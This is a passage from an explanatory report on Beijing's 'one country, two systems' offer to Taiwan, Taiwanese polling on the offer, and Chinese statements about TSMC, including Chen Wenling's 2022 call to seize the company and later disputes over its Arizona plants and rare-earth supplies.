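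The Taiwan Affairs Office repeated the invitation in September 2026, after Taiwanese scholars wrote about the formula and steps towards unification. On September 9 its spokesperson Chen Binhua said it was normal for people on the two sides to disagree, and promised that the form used in Taiwan would "fully absorb" both sides' opinions, Xinhua reported. Two weeks later Zhu Fenglian offered consultations to Taiwanese parties, groups and individuals who accept the 1992 Consensus and oppose independence. She said earlier and broader discussion could bring Taiwan more economic benefits, according to Xinhua.

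Both spokespeople stayed close to the 2022 wording. In Xinhua's accounts, neither restored the pledge on troops or said which powers Taiwan would keep. Critics in Taiwan therefore have little to judge the offer by except the places where Beijing has already applied it.

### Hong Kong as a precedent

Beijing promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years when it took over the city from Britain in 1997. After mass protests in 2019, it imposed a national security law in 2020, which the authorities used against the democracy movement and independent media. In 2021 it rewrote the election rules so that only candidates vetted as "patriots" could stand. Steiner says the city's autonomy began eroding earlier, with a 2014 State Council white paper, and cites UN criticism that the authorities interpreted the security law too broadly and applied it arbitrarily.

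The State Council defends this record in its 2022 white paper. It calls one country, two systems "a resounding success" in Hong Kong and Macao and blames Hong Kong's unrest on "anti-China agitators" inside and outside the city. It says order and prosperity returned after Beijing made "some appropriate improvements". It accuses the DPP of misrepresenting the formula and expects Taiwan's people to come to understand it better.

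The main Taiwanese objection is about who can limit autonomy and when, and restored order in Hong Kong does not answer it. Beijing decided that national security in Hong Kong required new laws and new tests for candidates, and the white paper's conditions would allow it to do the same in Taiwan. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council made this connection when it replied to the Xinhua commentaries. According to Lingua Sinica, it said that "patriots" in Hong Kong means Communist Party loyalists and that the Taiwanese "will not be fooled".

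Steiner says the formula's prospects in Taiwan were already bleak before events in Hong Kong made them worse.

### How Taiwan has responded

The DPP government rejects the offer. In August 2022 the Mainland Affairs Council called the white paper "wishful thinking" and said only Taiwan's 23 million people could decide the island's future, Axios reported. The KMT's position is more complicated, because it accepts the 1992 Consensus that Beijing requires for talks. Brookings' *Will Taiwanese accept Xi Jinping's version of 'One China'?* notes that KMT chairwoman Cheng Li-wun has moved away from the party's older phrase "one China, different interpretations". She now uses "1992 Consensus, oppose Taiwanese independence", which closely matches Xi's language.

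Large majorities in Taiwan oppose "one country, two systems". The council's polls put opposition at 84.4 percent in April 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *Huge majority of Taiwanese reject 'one country, two systems'*, 2025) and 81.2 percent in August 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *70% in Taiwan view Chinese coast guard patrols as 'ill will'*, 2026). In November 2026, after Xi had again endorsed the formula, opposition was 83.2 percent, the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported.

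The council is part of a government that campaigns against the formula, so independent polls are a useful check. In September 2026 the pollster Tai Li-an found that 75.7 percent could not accept the formula and 12.1 percent could (謝, 2026, *戴立安民調》高達75.7%的民眾、泛藍也過半無法接受「一國兩制」*). Even among KMT supporters, 49.6 percent could not accept it and 38.9 percent could.

The size of the minority who would accept the formula depends on how the question is worded. A poll that Tai had run in April found 22.4 percent willing to accept it. In October, the council asked whether people would accept it even if it meant Communist Party rule and the loss of freedom and democracy, and only 7.2 percent agreed. *陸委會10月最新民調「百萬人接受一國兩制」* (張, 2026) reports that the commentator Huang Wei-han attributes the drop to changes in phrases about peaceful unification and the absence of war. The October question steers people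 towards refusing, but even in the April poll more than three-quarters did not say they would accept.

Young people's views are also awkward for Beijing, which expects contact with the mainland to win them over. Tai found that the younger the respondents, the less acceptable they considered the formula. Brookings found the same in a survey of 1,195 voters taken in April 2026, within a week of Cheng's visit to Beijing.

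Taiwanese voters are more open to dealing with Beijing than to accepting its terms. Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll by a foundation of cross-strait specialists in which 58 percent rejected the one-China principle as a precondition for political talks, down from over 70 percent. In the Brookings survey, 41 percent of all respondents supported Cheng's slogan and 18 percent supported one country, two systems. Among KMT-aligned voters, the figures were about 80 percent and fewer than 40 percent.

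Brookings infers that many Taiwanese voters see the 1992 Consensus as a way to keep relations calm and preserve the status quo. Xi treats it as a step towards one country, two systems. If a future KMT government reopened talks on the basis of the Consensus, Beijing could misread support for dialogue as support for unification.

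## What do Chinese officials and commentators say about TSMC?

The best-known Chinese statement about TSMC comes from Chen Wenling, an economist at a government think tank. On May 30, 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she told a forum at Renmin University in Beijing that China must take the company if the West sanctioned China as it had sanctioned Russia. Officials, by contrast, mostly accuse Taiwan's government of handing TSMC to the United States.

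### Chen Wenling's speech

Chen was chief economist and deputy director of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, oversees the centre, according to the Taipei Times. Government and private sources fund it, according to eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions says economist*. About a week after the forum, the news site Guancha, which The Japan Times describes as nationalistic, published the speech under a headline saying that China could not let TSMC move to the United States.

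Her subject was how China should prepare for American containment. In the translation in Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, she urged Beijing to identify advantages that would scare its opponents and cause them "irreversible losses", to support Russia openly and to cooperate more with Europe. She also said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions", China must take back Taiwan and, as it rebuilt its supply chains, take TSMC, which "originally belonged to China". She added that TSMC was speeding up its move to the United States, where it planned to build six plants.

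The Taipei Times and The Japan Times carried Bloomberg's English wording, "we must seize TSMC", while Chinascope has "get hold of". "Seize" suggests force and "get hold of" could describe a purchase, but the difference matters little because China takes Taiwan first in both versions. The versions also differ on the American plants. In Chinascope's, China "absolutely cannot" let the transfer succeed. In Bloomberg's, it must not let "all the goals of the transfer" be achieved, which may concede that some of the plants would go ahead.

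The claim that TSMC "originally belonged to China" is weak. TSMC was founded in Taiwan in 1987, and the PRC has never owned it. The claim holds only if Taiwan's businesses are Chinese because Taiwan is Chinese, which extends the one-China principle from territory to private property. Two months later, the State Council promised in its white paper to protect private property on the island.

Press reports on the scholar's speech mention no Chinese official who endorsed or disowned it, and TSMC declined to comment. Bloomberg gave the speech too much weight when it described the remarks as among the most prominent signs of how Beijing sees Taiwan's chip industry.

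### Would taking TSMC answer sanctions?

Western governments sanctioned Russia after it invaded Ukraine, but Chen made sanctions the reason for an attack. Tom's Hardware's *"We Must Seize TSMC" Urges Senior Chinese Economist* calls this "topsy-turvy", since China could expect similar sanctions if it invaded Taiwan but not if it left the status quo alone. The Taipei Times also found it unclear how her scenario could happen.

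The West might, for example, impose severe sanctions on China before any attack on Taiwan if China supported Russia as openly as she called for in her speech. But even then, an invasion would give hesitant governments a reason to join in and those already imposing sanctions a reason to keep them. Invading could relieve the pressure only if what China gained from TSMC outweighed the harm from broader and longer sanctions.

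Sanctions are also not among the Anti-Secession Law's conditions for using force, and Chen did not argue that they would exhaust the chances of peaceful unification. She treated Taiwan as a means of economic defence, whereas the official texts present unification as an end in itself.

### Could China run the plants after an invasion?

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, responded in a July 2022 interview with CNN (2022) that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would make its factories "non-operable". The factories rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and diagnostic software. During the pandemic, TSMC's engineers used augmented-reality lenses to work with engineers in the Netherlands and California.

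Liu had an interest in persuading Beijing that an attack would gain it nothing, but other evidence supports him. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the very fine circuit patterns on TSMC's most advanced chips. ASML assured Dutch officials that it could disable TSMC's machines remotely, according to unnamed sources in DW's *消息人士：一旦中国侵台 ASML可远程瘫痪台积电EUV* (2024). American restrictions would be another obstacle. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) points out that the controls Washington imposed on China in October 2022 cover chipmaking machines and human assistance as well as advanced chips. Washington would have every reason to apply them to a captured plant.

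Staffing is a less certain barrier. TSMC already runs two plants in mainland China, an older one in Shanghai and one in Nanjing that started making 16-nanometre chips in 2018. *Star Hostage* (2025), an analysis of TSMC's place in the AI race, describes the Nanjing line as among the most advanced in the country and finds that engineers and support staff appear to move in significant numbers between TSMC's mainland plants and Chinese-owned ones. Chinese firms are therefore probably already gaining some of TSMC's know-how. But the 16-nanometre process is several generations behind the N3 process that AI chips are moving to, and experience at Nanjing would not replace ASML's engineers or a supply of Japanese chemicals.

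In April 2026 Zhang Han, a Taiwan Affairs Office spokesperson, promised that after peaceful unification the mainland would make up for Taiwan's shortages of oil, gas and industrial raw materials, according to a translation by the Taiwan Security Monitor. These supplies would help factories that use a lot of electricity, but would not replace the specialised foreign equipment and services that Liu listed.

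Liu's argument also applies only to the use of force. Collins and Erickson examine whether Beijing could gain control of Taiwan's chip industry without invading. If it did, the plants would be intact and many of the staff might stay. Foreign suppliers would have to decide whether to keep serving TSMC, though their governments might make that decision instead.

### The case for denying TSMC to the United States

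Chen's proposal makes more sense if the aim is to deprive the United States of TSMC. China would then gain from the plants standing idle, so it would hardly matter that China could not run them.

The argument depends on the United States losing more than China if both lost TSMC. American AI companies could not quickly replace TSMC, while China has already lost part of what the company could offer. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, the Biden administration's export controls cut China off from advanced chips and chipmaking tools to deny it the computing power for frontier AI. The Trump administration relaxed some of the restrictions but still aims for American dominance. Chinese chipmakers would also face weaker competition without TSMC.

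The Tom's Hardware article *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* reports an analyst's theory that China would rather destroy the company than capture it. The analyst argues that an invasion would also disrupt South Korea's chipmakers and increase demand for Chinese chips.

This reading also explains why the six American plants worried Chen so much. Each plant TSMC opens in Arizona reduces what China could take away by blockading or attacking Taiwan. Her call for advantages that would cause opponents "irreversible losses" fits this reasoning too. But the denial argument is largely inferred. Chen talked about TSMC as part of rebuilding China's supply chains, which assumes the plants would still work.

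A war would also hurt China. Liu told CNN that Chinese customers provided about 10 percent of TSMC's business in 2022, all of it in the consumer market, and that they would suddenly lose their most advanced components. He thought this would make people "think twice". China would also suffer from the war itself and the sanctions that followed. Denying others TSMC's chips would be a poor reason to start a war, though it might be an added benefit for a government that had already decided to fight.

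### The American proposal to destroy the plants

Six months before Chen spoke, a US Army War College journal published an article that also assumed China would want TSMC. The article proposed making the destruction of TSMC's plants an automatic result of a Chinese invasion. insideHPC's *Chip Geopolitics* (2022) reported that the aim was to make Taiwan "unwantable".

Jared McKinney, one of the two, later argued in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Taiwan should destroy the plants to keep them out of Chinese hands. The National Interest's *In a Cross-Strait Scenario, Taiwan's Semiconductors are Irrelevant* summarises the reasoning, which is that China could use captured EUV machines to develop its own alternative. This partly answers Liu, because China could still take apart and study a machine that no longer prints chips.

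The threat to destroy TSMC's plants could deter Beijing only if Beijing wanted to use them. If it wanted to deny them to the United States, American or Taiwanese demolition teams would achieve that for it.

eeNews Europe suggested that Chen's speech could be read as a response to the War College article and as a diplomatic warning to Washington. The evidence for a direct reply is thin. The passages that Chinascope translated don't mention the article, and her complaint was that TSMC was moving to America, not that Americans might blow it up.

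A cruder reaction appeared online in September 2022, when an account on a video platform posted a video claiming in its title that the United States had decided to destroy TSMC and that Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, had confirmed it. The title was in the simplified characters used on the mainland, and a synthetic voice read the script over still photographs. The video circulated with a message claiming that Washington had bombed the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline and would hardly hesitate to bomb TSMC. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found no such statement by Yellen or the US government and traced the story to the War College article, which expressed its authors' personal views. The fact-check does not link the account to the Chinese government, but the story fit Beijing's argument that Taiwan cannot trust the United States.

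Some American writers think the discussion misjudges China. The National Interest article argues that Beijing, unlike everyone else, is not focused on semiconductors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States could keep China from taking over the company without destroying anything, which is consistent with Liu's account of how fragile the plants are.

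Chips do not appear to be the reason Beijing claims Taiwan. The PRC had claimed the island for almost four decades when TSMC was founded, and neither the Anti-Secession Law nor the 2022 white paper mentions TSMC or chips. The chip industry could still affect how Beijing pursues its claim and what it expects to lose by attacking.

### What the Taiwan Affairs Office says about Arizona

Officials do want closer ties with Taiwan's chip industry. The Zhong Taiwen articles of October 2025 proposed combining Taiwan's integrated circuit industry with the mainland's. This is the nearest official equivalent to Chen's proposal, but the articles present the combination as a benefit to Taiwan and do not mention taking over companies.

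At its press briefings, the office has mostly attacked TSMC's expansion in the United States. In December 2024, its spokesperson Zhu Fenglian said Taiwan's industries would lose their competitive edge if the DPP kept "selling out" the island (Xin, 2024, *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries*). In February 2025, when American media were reporting talks about TSMC taking a stake in the US chipmaker Intel, Beijing said Taiwan was giving its chip industry away as a "souvenir" in return for political support (The Edge Malaysia, 2025, *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US*).

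China's Taiwan Affairs Office repeated the accusation in 2026. In January, when a reporter asked about Lai Ching-te's hope for a tax agreement that would help TSMC stay in Arizona long term, the office replied that Lai would go as far as "destroying the roots of Taiwan's industry" to gain foreign support for independence, in the Taiwan Security Monitor's translation. In April, its spokesperson Zhang Han made the same charge about Lai's "non-red supply chain", a plan for industrial networks that avoid China.

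On July 8 another spokesperson, Chen Binhua, answered a question about Taiwanese fears that TSMC was becoming "USMC". He said the DPP was using the company's American investment as a "token of allegiance" and helping Washington take control of the island's best industries, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026). The newspaper added that Taiwan's government had approved six rounds of investment in TSMC's US subsidiary, totaling $44 billion.

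Eight days later, C.C. Wei, Liu's successor as chairman, announced that TSMC would invest a further $100 billion in advanced chipmaking and packaging in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026). That brought its total announced investment in the United States to $265 billion, up from $12 billion when it announced its first Phoenix plant in 2020.

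*Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the project's fifth phase as part of the same $265 billion. At the ground-breaking on December 4, President Trump said that TSMC had just added another $100 billion, for a total of $365 billion, and corrected his commerce secretary for using the lower figure. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026) reported that TSMC said afterwards the total was still $265 billion. The $44 billion is the amount Taipei has approved, while the $265 billion is what the company plans to spend over the life of the project.

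Chen Wenling's warning that TSMC would build six plants was early but broadly right about the scale. At the time, TSMC had announced only one, though media reports had mentioned six. By December 2026 the company planned about four more plants beyond an original six, plus two packaging plants.

The office's explanation for the expansion is less convincing. The DPP government approved the investments and Lai has encouraged them, but Washington has pushed hard for them too. It offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips to make producers build in the United States. Taiwan's government responded to that threat by calling the chip trade with America "win-win", according to the Taipei Times. A Taiwanese government of any party would have found it hard to refuse Washington, and TSMC has its own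 reasons to build near its largest customers.

Chen Wenling and the spokespeople both object to the transfer of plants. She wanted China to take TSMC if sanctions came, while the spokespeople tell the Taiwanese public that the DPP is giving away the island's most valuable industry and that closer ties with the mainland would serve it better.

### Rare earths and export controls

China also has some influence over TSMC's supplies. It restricts exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and other components of industrial machinery, and of the technology for processing them. In October 2026, after reports that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for alternatives to mainland rare earths, Chen Binhua called the reports untrue and accused those behind them of "ulterior motives". He said in Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*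 (2026) that the controls were meant to "regulate exports" rather than "prohibit exports". He blamed the risks to the chip industry on those trying to contain China's technology companies.

The distinction is real, since a company can still buy under a system of controls, but it is only partly reassuring because Beijing keeps the power to delay or refuse a shipment. Suppliers would have reason to look for alternatives even if China never used that power against TSMC.

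A week later, Taiwan's government said it was considering tighter controls on high-tech exports, including advanced chips, which could limit sales to the mainland. Zhu Fenglian said this would obstruct normal business and that attempts to blockade China's development would never stop its progress, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S.* (2026). She also said China was committed to self-reliance in science and technology.

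Chinese commentators had recommended the same course earlier. A 2023 commentary translated by CSIS called on China to use its position as the world's largest market to retaliate against American restrictions. It also urged China to concentrate resources on a domestic chip production chain so that foreign embargoes would stop hurting its leading firms, whereas Chen Wenling had proposed seizing TSMC.

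To support Zhu's point, Xinhua reported that China's computing power for AI had grown 146 percent in a year, to 2,592 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second). The figure does not show how much of that capacity runs on Chinese-made chips, so it does not measure China's self-reliance. In the same reply, Zhu urged companies on both sides of the strait to cooperate more closely in these fields.
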